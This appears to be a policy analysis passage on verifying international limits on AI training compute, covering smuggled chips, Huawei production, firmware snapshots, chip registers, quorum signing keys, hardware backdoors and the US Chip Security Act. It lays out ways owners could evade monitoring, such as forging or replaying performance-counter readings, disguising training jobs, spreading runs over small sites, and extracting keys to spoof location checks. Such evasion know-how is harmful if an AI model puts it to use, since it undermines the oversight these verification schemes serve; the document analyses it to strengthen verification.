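Smuggled chips are a harder problem because their owners already have a reason to hide them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in breach of American export controls, about 3% of the world's stock at the time. The estimate combines an approach based on alleged diversions of chips with one based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. It is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. More recently, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips had reached China through Malaysia.

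Even the low estimate of 290,000 chips would be enough for 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if they were all in one place, but they probably aren't. One seller in China told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. But two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the cases that Epoch AI collected, so some buyers may have a great many. To cheat with these chips, a government would have to gather them or link the sites that hold them. A government that wanted to comply could offer an amnesty to owners who declared theirs. Many of the chips are H100s or newer and could run the updated firmware.

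Gaming cards can also train models, but Epoch AI's totals leave them out, and Shavit's proposal exempts them. His main technical reason is that they have slower connections to each other. If a gaming card does a sixth as many operations per second as an H100, replacing 100,000 H100s would take 600,000 cards, plus more to make up for the time lost waiting for each other's results. That purchase would be conspicuous, but not impossible for a state. Gaming cards are a more serious gap in enforcing rules with low compute thresholds, and in preventing people from running a forbidden model once it exists, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training one.

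Spreading a training run over many small sites does not evade firmware on the chips, because they take snapshots wherever they are and are just as likely to be included in a random sample of the world's chips. It does help an owner hide unmonitored chips. If the owner divided 50,000 H100s among 100 sites, each site would draw only about 0.7 megawatts and look much like any other small data centre. The owner would have to use training methods that need little communication between sites. Startups have trained only fairly small models across continents this way, so this looks like a smaller loophole than smuggling, although it could grow as the methods improve.

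### Chips made in China

Huawei's chips are a small part of world production but an increasingly important part of China's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 100,000 Ascend 910B chips and 12,500 of the faster 910C in each of the first three quarters of 2024. Together these were equivalent to about 45,000 Nvidia H100s a quarter, with rough margins of error. By the last quarter of 2025, the figure was 132,000. Epoch AI reported that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, largely because official exports of Nvidia's chips had paused. The comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which real workloads may not reach. Cambricon, another Chinese company, also makes AI chips.

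China has much less computing power than the United States. Since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

But a small share of the world's capacity is still a lot of computing. SpaceX's AI company xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If xAI has done so, Horinger has nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents and could complete the 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the first example. The chips Huawei made in the last three months of 2025 could do about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, close to the size of Grok 4's run. Both calculations assume that Huawei's chips run at 40% of their rated speed, as H100s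 do.

A rule in Nvidia's firmware would not affect any of these chips. An Ascend chip checks its firmware against Huawei's key, so it would reject a version signed by Nvidia, and the American government can't order Huawei to sign one. Huawei would have to write its own recording firmware, and the Chinese government would have to require it on every Ascend chip. Foreign verifiers would then have to confirm that Huawei's version recorded what it was supposed to. If Nvidia's chips carried the firmware and Huawei's didn't, Chinese buyers would have another reason to prefer Huawei's, besides their government's objections to foreign chips.

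### Training, inference and science on the same chips

Even an owner who declares every chip will want some exempted. Snapshots would slow down chips that run finished models or scientific simulations, without producing evidence of training. Universities and small research groups may find the paperwork too expensive. Shavit sees no straightforward way for firmware to recognize which jobs are training, and concludes that some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves this problem. The verifier could then give guarantees only about the chips that owners let it monitor.

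This is a very large concession, because if 5% of a stock of 50 million chips were exempt, those chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than eight times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. An owner's description of its business is also not enough to decide which chips should be exempt. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, but it does this with large transformers, the same kind of network as a language model.

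Shavit suggests several ways to limit the exemptions. The tools that turn scientific programs into machine code could sign their output, so that the chip could check that it came from an approved tool. Alternatively, every chip could occasionally save a copy of its memory and program, and inspectors could decide afterwards whether the job was training. Exempt chips could also have restricted connections, although inspectors would need a way to confirm how the owner had linked them. The verifier could also use its bargaining power to bring a growing share of chips under monitoring.

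Researchers have recently tried to recognize training from the chip's physical behavior. A GPU's performance counters report measurements such as temperature, clock speed, power draw, memory use and data transfers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read Nvidia's counters once a second and trained a classifier to tell training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time across different hardware when the owner was not trying to disguise the work. The method doesn't slow the chip down or reveal weights or training data.

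An accuracy of 98.2% would still produce many false alarms if training were rare. Suppose 100 chips out of 10,000 are training and the classifier is wrong about 1.8% of each group. It would flag 98 of the chips that were training and 178 that were not. A verifier could use the classifier to decide where to look first, but not to accuse anyone. Combining readings from many hours and many connected chips should reduce the errors, as long as the classifier doesn't misclassify the same job every time.

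Deception is the bigger problem. The owner's software reports the counters, so the owner can forge them or replay readings from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari propose remedies that include signed start-up for the monitoring software and an authenticated channel for the readings, both of which trusted firmware could provide. But an owner can also alter the training job itself so that its true readings look like those of a different kind of job. Rahman and Tajdari tested this kind of evasion too, and those results would matter much more to a treaty verifier than the 98.2%.

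Sensors outside the chip don't rely on the owner's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) takes this approach. To fool a sensor that picks up a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, the owner would have to change how the chip physically carries out its work, which would probably slow it down. But the emissions may also reveal details of a developer's model. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (2022), Maia and colleagues used a GPU's magnetic signals to reconstruct the structure of the networks it was running. A developer might object to revealing this as strongly as to an inspection.

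Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. During this stage, many chips only generate the model's attempts at tasks, which is the same operation as answering users. A classifier could correctly label these chips as doing inference and still miss their part in a training run. Snapshots of the weights offer another clue, because the weights change repeatedly during reinforcement learning but stay the same while a finished model serves users. The weights also change when a company replaces the model it offers, so inspectors would have to compare the changes with the owner's account of its releases. Inference chips would have to record snapshots too, which rules out the largest exemption owners would ask for.

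### A register of chips

A verifier can't choose a random sample of chips without a list of them. Shavit proposes that the countries that produce AI chips track each chip from the factory, so that nobody can stockpile chips and declare only some of them.

1. The factory reports how many working AI chips it has made. Most entries would begin with TSMC, the dominant manufacturer.
2. The designer enters each chip's serial number and the public key that matches its secret identity key.
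3. Whoever sells or moves a chip reports the change, and the new owner takes responsibility for it.
4. Inspectors compare the serial numbers of the chips they sample with the register, to confirm that the owner hasn't secretly resold them.
5. When a chip fails, the owner hands it in or proves that it has destroyed it.

Concentrated ownership would help. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies could therefore register most of the existing stock from their own records.

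The remaining 29% would take far more work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the world's capacity to customers outside its main named groups. Chip designers often sell to companies that assemble servers, so a designer's sales records may not show who finally received the chips. According to reports, one Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only 86,000 at its sites. A register would reveal such a discrepancy sooner, but someone would still have to find the missing chips.

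The register would have to be very accurate. If 0.1% of a stock of 50 million chips went missing, or if owners falsely reported that many as destroyed, someone could use the missing chips to complete a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Errors at the factory could be even worse, since a 1% undercount of a year's production at the late-2026 rate would hide 500,000 H100-equivalents. To check the count, inspectors would need to know how many chips on each silicon wafer work, which manufacturers treat as a trade secret.

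Taiwan would therefore have to let outsiders audit TSMC's output, and the US would have to make registration a condition of sale for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. China would need to do the same for its own factories, since a register that began at TSMC would miss the chips China makes itself. The other producers could refuse to supply unregistered owners, but that would not stop a country from using its own chips. Shavit suggests that the US might be able to relax its export restrictions if it and China agreed on acceptable uses for the controlled chips and could verify those uses. This could give China an incentive to register its chips, because it would gain access to better ones.

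## Why rival states distrust each other's chips and signing keys

Suppose that every AI chip in the world were on a register and ran firmware that recorded training. A government might still refuse to rely on the records, because foreign companies had designed the chips, written the firmware and kept the signing keys. The case for refusing has five steps:

1. The verifier relies on what the chip reports.
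2. The report is only as honest as the chip's design, manufacture, firmware and keys.
3. One state's companies control these.
4. The other state can't prove that they contain nothing hidden.
5. So one side has to trust the other.

A regulator dealing with domestic companies can mostly disregard this argument because it can investigate both the chipmaker and the chip's owner, but rival states have no such power over each other.

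### Testing the argument

In the snapshot design, the verifier relies on the chip. Inspectors start from a hash that the chip recorded, so if it recorded nothing during a forbidden run, they have nothing to ask the owner about. Governments would also have other evidence. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained buildings and front companies, and to notice when a rival's AI researchers suddenly change their habits. These methods could uncover a secret data centre, but they would reveal much less about a declared one whose chips gave false reports.

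A single dishonest designer, manufacturer or firmware developer can make a chip's reports worthless. A backdoor, a hidden function that lets an outsider read from the chip or control it, could be part of the design or added at the factory. The firmware's developers could leave certain training runs out of the record. A maker that kept copies of the chips' secret identity keys could sign false reports without using the chips. Inspectors can look for damage when an owner tampers with a chip, but a function that the maker built in causes none and may be in every chip of that model.

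Aarne and Petrie note that no country has the whole supply chain for frontier chips. American companies design Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips and hold their signing keys, but TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. Huawei controls the design, firmware and keys of its Ascend chips. Dividing the work between countries would reassure China only if each participant could check the others, because otherwise it would add more places where someone could hide a function.

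The final step is the weakest because it assumes that only one side makes the part that produces the report. If each government built its own part, and the system accepted a result only when both parts agreed, neither government would need to trust the other's part.

### American chips and Chinese chips

Which state has reason to worry depends on who made the chips and who uses them. The table covers only what the maker might have done, not tampering by the owner.

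| Chips under inspection | What the owner fears | What the verifier fears |
|---|---|---|
| American chips in China | The maker could spy on the chips or disable them. | Little, since the maker is American too. |
| Chinese chips in China | Little. | The chips could falsely report that China is complying. |
| American chips in the US | Little. | The chips could falsely report that the US is complying. |

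States that use foreign chips worry about a kill switch, a function that would let an outsider disable the chips remotely. Chinese regulators have already raised this concern with Nvidia. A state checking a rival's training worries that the rival's chips will send false reports. If China and the United States both used only American chips, China would worry that its own chips could be disabled and that those in American data centres could send false reports. If each country used only its own chips, neither would fear a kill switch, but each would have to rely on reports from hardware that its rival had made.

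Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking a rule on AI development would require many compromised chips, whereas stealing a powerful model might require only one. A check that reliably detects when 10,000 chips have been altered could therefore protect the verifier from a false report but still leave the model's owner open to theft.

Disconnecting the chips from outside networks would help protect their owner from a kill switch, and Petrie and colleagues designed flexHEG so that it could work offline. But a kill switch hidden in the chip could still stop it on a particular date without a connection.

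### Why nobody can prove that a chip is clean

Testing can show that a chip does what its maker promised, but ruling out hidden functions is much harder because one might respond only to an input that no tester would think to try.

Publishing a design does not by itself remove this distrust. Aarne and Petrie give the example of two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Both were public, but people have long suspected that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, put subtle weaknesses in them. Whether or not the suspicions are correct, they show why a rival government might not accept a public design by American experts.

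Someone could also alter a chip during fabrication. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites research showing that such a change can be nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. AI chips also depend on other components, such as the processors that turn light in a fibre cable into data. According to Cankaya, securing the supply of these processors takes years and expensive facilities, even when they have to satisfy only one country's security agencies.

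The same problem arose much earlier in nuclear arms control. To confirm that a state is dismantling its warheads, an inspector has to know that the object being dismantled is a real warhead. The owner won't show detailed measurements, because they would reveal how the weapon works. Researchers have tried to build devices that take the measurements and display only a yes or a no. The owner worries that such a device might secretly store the design, and the inspector worries that it might display a yes for a fake. With AI chips, the owner's corresponding worry is that someone will steal its model, and the inspector's is that the chip's report will be false.

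Cankaya writes that researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Some researchers now try to avoid electronics in the most sensitive step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a proposal by R. Scott Kemp and colleagues to protect the secret measurements with a kind of hash that needs neither electronics nor software.

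This is strong evidence that the problem is hard, since a device that measures a warhead is far simpler than an AI chip. It is weaker evidence that the problem can't be solved, because governments have had little need to agree on such a device. Fuller's *Verification on the Road to Zero* notes that American and Russian reductions mainly limited delivery systems and only marginally addressed warheads. Governments might have made more progress with more urgency and money.

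Fuller also explains that imperfect verification was tolerable because both countries kept such large arsenals that a little cheating by one would not have left the other defenceless. An AI agreement might lack this safety margin. If one forbidden training run could give a state a decisive advantage, its rival's legal chips and models might be no protection.

### Who could hold the signing key

A state that wants to misuse a rival's chips may not need a hidden function at all. Whoever has the signing key can change what the chips do with an ordinary update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open who should have this power, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, a group that can act once enough of its members agree. The main candidates have different weaknesses:

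| Key holder | Advantage | Likely objection from a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | It already has the key and knows the hardware, so it can repair flaws quickly. | Its government could order it to sign a harmful update. |
| One government | It can act quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. | It could exempt its own chips or disable its rival's. |
| International body | No state controls the key directly. | A state could pressure or infiltrate the staff, and one stolen key would compromise every chip. |
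| Quorum of states | No state can change the rules alone. | Allies could outvote a rival, and disagreements could delay urgent repairs. |

Letting the chipmaker hold the signing key seems workable for domestic regulation but is hard to imagine in a treaty. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own governments.

Each government could instead control the chips in its own country. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that need a licence from the government of the country where they operate. This would remove the fear of a foreign kill switch and could help a government stop criminals from using powerful chips. But it would not restrain the government itself, which could license its own forbidden training run. It would also give officials considerable power over individual companies.

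An international body would have to decide who inside it could use the key. If a director could use it alone, states would compete to influence the director. If the members had to approve each use, the body would in effect be a quorum with a secretariat. The quorum option has therefore received the most detailed work.

### How a quorum works

Suppose n states each have a key, and a chip accepts an update only if k of them sign it. Any k states can then change the rules. Blocking a change takes n − k + 1 states, because their refusal leaves fewer than k to sign.

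Suppose five states each have a key. If chips require four signatures, any four states can change the rules and any two can block a change, but no state can do either alone. If chips require only two signatures, any two states can change the rules even if the other three object, and blocking a change takes four states.

Requiring two signatures out of five also allows contradictory updates. States A and B could sign one version while C and D signed another, and a chip would accept either. If more than half of the states must sign, this can happen only if some state signs both versions. With four signatures out of five, any two groups that approve an update share at least three members.

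The same numbers determine what happens when keys are stolen or lost. With k = 4, a thief would need four keys to forge an update, but losing two would make further updates impossible. With k = 2, a thief would need only two keys, but updates could continue until four were lost. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues listed stolen and deleted keys among the open questions for flexHEG research.

If four of the five states holding keys are allies, a rule requiring four signatures lets them impose any change on the fifth. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto. Requiring all five signatures would give them one, but it would give every smaller state one too. Another solution is to give the major powers extra votes. For example, if the United States and China have two votes each, three other states have one each, and a change needs six of the seven votes, either major power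 can block a change by refusing, but a single smaller state can't, because the other states still have six votes.

A quorum may also have the power to change its own membership. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, an update can change the list of signers or the number of signatures needed for later updates. Without another safeguard, four states out of five could sign an update that removed the fifth. A cautious state would want changes to the list to require unanimity, even if ordinary updates didn't. Petrie and Aarne allow for different thresholds. They suggest, for instance, that replacing the whole system could require a large majority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures.

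### FlexHEG's scheme for joint rule changes

Aarne and Petrie prefer to give a veto to each member of a small group of major states or blocs, which they call approvers. Smaller states could act together as one approver. The scheme would work as follows:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer puts every approver's public key into each secure processor.
2. All the approvers have to sign a change to the rules before a chip will accept it.
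3. Each update has a limited lifetime, such as three months. If it expires and the owner has not installed a newer one, the chip locks.
4. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current one.

Requiring unanimous approval makes it hard for one country to use the system for its own political aims. It also lets the approver most willing to accept risk decide how strict the rules can be. If two governments think a new kind of training is dangerous and the third doesn't, the chips will keep allowing it. Adding more approvers makes agreement slower, which could be a serious problem when AI is changing quickly.

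Without the extensions in step 4, one approver could use its veto to lock every chip by refusing to sign anything for three months. Requiring a majority only partly solves this. If there are three approvers, two of them could withhold extensions until the third made concessions.

Letting a single approver extend the lifetime would prevent that kind of blackmail, but it would make cheating easier. A state could agree to a stricter update, then secretly extend the old version's lifetime and keep running it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed. Remote attestation would reveal the old version if the verifier could query those chips, but the state could claim that they had been lost in transit.

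Proving that a government has signed an update is easy, because anyone can check the signature. Petrie and Aarne note that proving it has not signed another one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the government's key. They suggest keeping each approver's key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and will not approve conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research. All the approvers would also have to trust the processor.

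Expiring licences raise the same conflict between preventing a shutdown and preventing cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could accept a licence from any one of several major states. With five states, this is a quorum with k = 1. A chip would stop only if all five refused to sign, so no rival could disable another country's computers alone. But a state that broke the agreement could keep its own chips running by signing their licences, so the arrangement would do little to restrain the five states themselves.

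Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, in which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would never have to accept an update, so they would install one only if it gave them more freedom. This would remove the fear of harsh new rules, but the first version would have to be very strict, and its security flaws would be as hard to repair as those in flexHEG's permanent fallback.

### When one side escapes the rules

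Aarne and Petrie worry most that one state will find a way around the controls while they still restrict its rivals' chips. If that state also has a veto, it can refuse to sign any update that would lift the controls on those chips. A hidden function in the secure processor could have the same effect, and the quorum would not prevent this, because the manufacturer could have tampered with the processor that checks the signatures.

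They use a simple model of two rival states to show when cheating pays. Each state values the continued agreement at 1. If one cheats, the agreement collapses and an unrestricted race begins. Let U be the value of winning the race, c the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and w the probability that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Cheating then pays if

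U × (1 − c) × w > 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, where U = 1.5 and c = 10%, cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if the first cheater's chance of winning, w, is above 74%. If its rival would notice quickly and respond, w might be 60%, which makes cheating worth 0.81, less than keeping the agreement. If a hidden function kept the rival's chips restricted for several months, w might rise to 90%, and cheating would be worth 1.2, more than keeping the agreement.

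The values of U, c and w are guesses. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe for both, which probably makes agreements look more stable than they are. But it shows why even a possible backdoor matters, since a state that suspects one may expect its rival to cheat and prefer to leave the agreement first. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than ones in which chips enforce the rules, because under verification a state that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips without restriction.

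### Making a hidden function risky to hide

A chipmaker that wants its backdoor to stay secret is a covert adversary, so making discovery likely may be enough to deter it. FlexHEG's designers don't need to prove that a chip has no backdoor. Their best proposals would eliminate, one at a time, the places where a backdoor could be hidden.

Aarne and Petrie would start with the design. They consider commercial chips a poor basis for a treaty because makers hurry to release them, entangle the security features with proprietary technology, and rarely plan for attacks by governments. An international group could instead build on open projects such as OpenTitan (a root of trust like Caliptra) or seL4 (a small operating system kernel). If experts from rival countries designed the new part together, they would have to justify every choice to each other, and a choice with no good technical reason would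 attract suspicion. They could also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, for firmware and the logic of a small processor. Formal verification works less well for physical enclosures, so Aarne and Petrie would give those the closest joint design work.

A chip maker could also publish harmless code and distribute different firmware. Reproducible builds can prevent this. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. The United States and China could each compile an update in their own laboratories and compare the hashes before signing it. But matching hashes can't reveal a mistake in the code that both countries overlooked, or a circuit that bypasses the firmware.

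To guard against sabotage at the factory, Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of supervision. Each bloc would have staff on site, and cameras would monitor the production lines. The machines could require an international representative's permission before making a different design. Each finished processor would go to a randomly chosen testing site run by someone other than its manufacturer. Buyers would also receive a random mixture of chips, so a saboteur who altered ten of them couldn't send those ten to a particular laboratory.

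Finally, inspectors would take perhaps one finished device in every thousand and test it thoroughly. They would feed it unusual inputs, try to trigger its defences against tampering, and photograph its circuits in detail to compare them with the approved design. If a saboteur has altered m devices and inspectors sample a fraction r of all devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

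1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

With r = 1/1,000, the chance of sampling at least one altered device is 63% if 1,000 devices have been altered and 90% if about 2,300 have. If a state had altered the 29,000 H100s it needed for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, the sample would contain about 29 of them on average, and the chance of missing them all would be negligible. With ten altered devices, the chance of sampling any is only 1%. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing false reports about large runs than at preventing theft through a few chips.

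The formula assumes that inspectors will recognize an altered device when they examine one. If they notice the alteration only 1% of the time, the chance of discovery with 29,000 altered devices falls from near certainty to about 25%. If their instruments can't detect that kind of alteration at all, examining more devices won't help. The research that Cankaya cites on changes during fabrication is most damaging to the proposal here, because the proposal depends on inspectors being able to see the difference. Random sampling also can't reveal a function that was part of the approved design.

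### Letting each side make its own part

If two states can't agree that any processor is safe, they can each supply one. In Aarne and Petrie's version, everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through two secure processors, one from each bloc. Both follow the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. An American backdoor that produced a false report would fail unless the Chinese processor produced the same one. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the result too, as long as they believed the two blocs weren't conspiring.

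The cost of duplicating the security hardware may be acceptable. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the hardware's overhead from 5% to 10% of an AI chip's cost.

The most direct answer to this distrust is to build a device with one processor from each bloc and require their answers to match. This protects much better against false reports than against a kill switch, because either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A majority vote among three processors would prevent this, but the third would have to come from a country that neither bloc expected to side with the other, and such a country may be hard to find.

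Someone would also have to interpret each technical mismatch, which Cankaya points out could result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but cheaters will claim that their equipment malfunctioned if it accepts every excuse. Cankaya recommends extensive testing to learn how often innocent errors occur, and an agreed procedure for investigating the remaining mismatches.

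Even with two processors, both sides have to trust the mechanism that compares their outputs and the enclosure that prevents anyone from bypassing it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with each bloc making one layer. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since the bloc that wants to prevent cheating has the best reason to make a strong enclosure. They would not do the same with the secure processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in it that restricted its rival's chips.

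### Cankaya's advice to stop pursuing shared trust in chips

In the 2026 working paper, Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust. Instead, each state should rely only on processors it made itself, and the two should check each other's results. Cankaya's own system monitors network cables, and the only parts of it that both sides must trust are simple ones without digital logic, such as fused-glass optical splitters.

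Nobody knows how to prove that a chip hasn't been compromised. New AI hardware also takes years to develop, and Cankaya wants a system that governments could add to existing data centres in weeks or months, using components already on sale. An international team that began designing a secure processor today would probably not finish in time to help with an agreement in the next year or two.

Cankaya asks specialists to correct the paper, which is still a draft and does not settle the matter. The proposal also has more in common with flexHEG than the advice suggests, since the design with two secure processors already assumes that neither bloc trusts the other's chip. The remaining dispute is over how much both sides must still trust in common. FlexHEG would need an enclosure and comparison mechanism acceptable to both sides on every AI chip or server, perhaps millions of them, many in buildings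 the owner controls. Cankaya's proposal would need far fewer shared parts, which would be easier to inspect, but guards and sensors would have to watch the data centre constantly.

Cankaya's advice to monitor the cables seems sound for verification in the next few years. Sampling and open designs could make a backdoor risky for a state that needed thousands of altered chips, but a suspicious government has no good way to measure the remaining risk. The advice is less convincing for agreements that need chips to halt a forbidden run automatically, because monitoring the cables doesn't stop a run. Governments that wanted automatic halting would still have to find hardware that both sides would accept in their data centres.

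## The American dispute over mandatory chip tracking

A government doesn't have to trust a rival to require security functions on its own companies' chips, but it does have to pass a law. The closest test so far is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make exporters of advanced AI chips check that nobody has diverted them to China or another restricted destination. The checks would cover a chip's location but not what it trains, so a chip in an approved data centre could pass them all while training a forbidden model.

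### Measuring distance by delay

The best-known way to check a chip's location is to time its answer to a message. In S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, describes cryptographic challenges that use technology already in the chips. As in remote attestation, the chip signs a random number and returns it, but here the number comes from a trusted server at a known place, which also times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light,

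d ≤ c × t / 2

where d is the distance to the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second) and t is the time between challenge and answer. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

If the answer arrives within 10 microseconds, the chip can be at most 1.5 km away, because light travels 3 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, which limits the cable to roughly 1 km. A check this precise needs a trusted device at or near the data centre. It also needs a very fast chip, because the response time includes signing the answer, and a small security processor may take longer than 10 microseconds just to sign.

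Export enforcement can work with much less precision. If a server in Singapore challenges a chip that should be in Johor, Malaysia, just across the strait, and receives the answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and light would need more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back. The 5-millisecond response therefore rules out China, while still allowing several milliseconds for the signature and network delays.

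An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its response, but can't make it look closer. Routing the traffic through another country would disguise an internet address, but here it only adds delay. A slow response proves little, because an ordinary network fault could also cause it. A chip that never responds might be in China, in storage or broken.

Delay-based location checks depend on the same secret key as remote attestation. A smuggler who extracted the key could use a cheap device in Malaysia to respond to the checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. That is good evidence that the timing works, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for a well-funded smuggler to extract the key.

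### How the requirement changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the House version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster had originally planned to go further, and told Reuters that he also wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence.

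The bill became looser over the following ten months. The first row of the table comes from the House bill as reproduced on congress.wiki, the second from an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published, and the third from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| Version | What an exported chip would need | Deadline after enactment |
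|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | A mechanism that implements location verification | 180 days |
| Proposed amendment, August 2025 | A mechanism that permits location verification | One year |
| House committee, March 2026 | A mechanism that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable | One year |

The last version no longer requires anyone to measure a chip's location. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department decides which kind to require. The main options already appeared in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year:

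- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certification by a company with its headquarters in the US that all the chips are accounted for, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them
- timed challenges from a trusted server, which the draft calls ping-based location verification
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department approves

If the department chose audits, chipmakers could comply without changing their chips. This makes the bill a weaker precedent for mandatory firmware than its name suggests.

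The committee's version also gives the department a year to write a rule requiring companies to tell it when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, including when there are signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, though it could decide not to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could arrive as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as December 2030. The original bill gave the department one year for the assessment and required it to act on the results.

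Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner might have time to move chips before the auditors came. The objection seems right, because Shavit's inspection scheme depends on the owner being unable to predict which chips inspectors will choose. A smuggler with notice of an audit could also borrow chips to fill the empty racks.

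### From committee to the defence bill

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that a group of companies signed a letter supporting the bill in June.

The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on military policy that Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the act would include the chip-tracking bill and two other export control bills. Success was still far from certain, because the year before, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence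 bill.

A smuggling inquiry changed the politics of the dispute. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a US indictment accuses Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, of helping divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies this. Lawmakers wanted to know whether a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had put national security at risk. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three chip bills shortly before Huang testified before the committee on 3 December.

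The House's final text followed on 8 December. According to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), it keeps the central requirement that exported data-centre AI chips have a security mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them. The requirement could cover the American chips that South Korean companies buy, and so affect allies as well as countries with a smuggling problem. The newspaper doesn't report which mechanisms qualify or when the requirement takes effect. If the text keeps the committee's definition, audits could still satisfy the requirement.

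The bill's neighbouring provisions are stricter. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to export chips above a certain performance threshold to companies from China and other countries of concern, and it could not change the threshold for 18 months. For each controlled chip below the threshold, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to American customers. As of 9 December the House had not voted, and the bill also needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

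### Nvidia's changing position

In May 2025, the month lawmakers introduced the bill, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Later that year Nvidia summed up its view of security functions in chips as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

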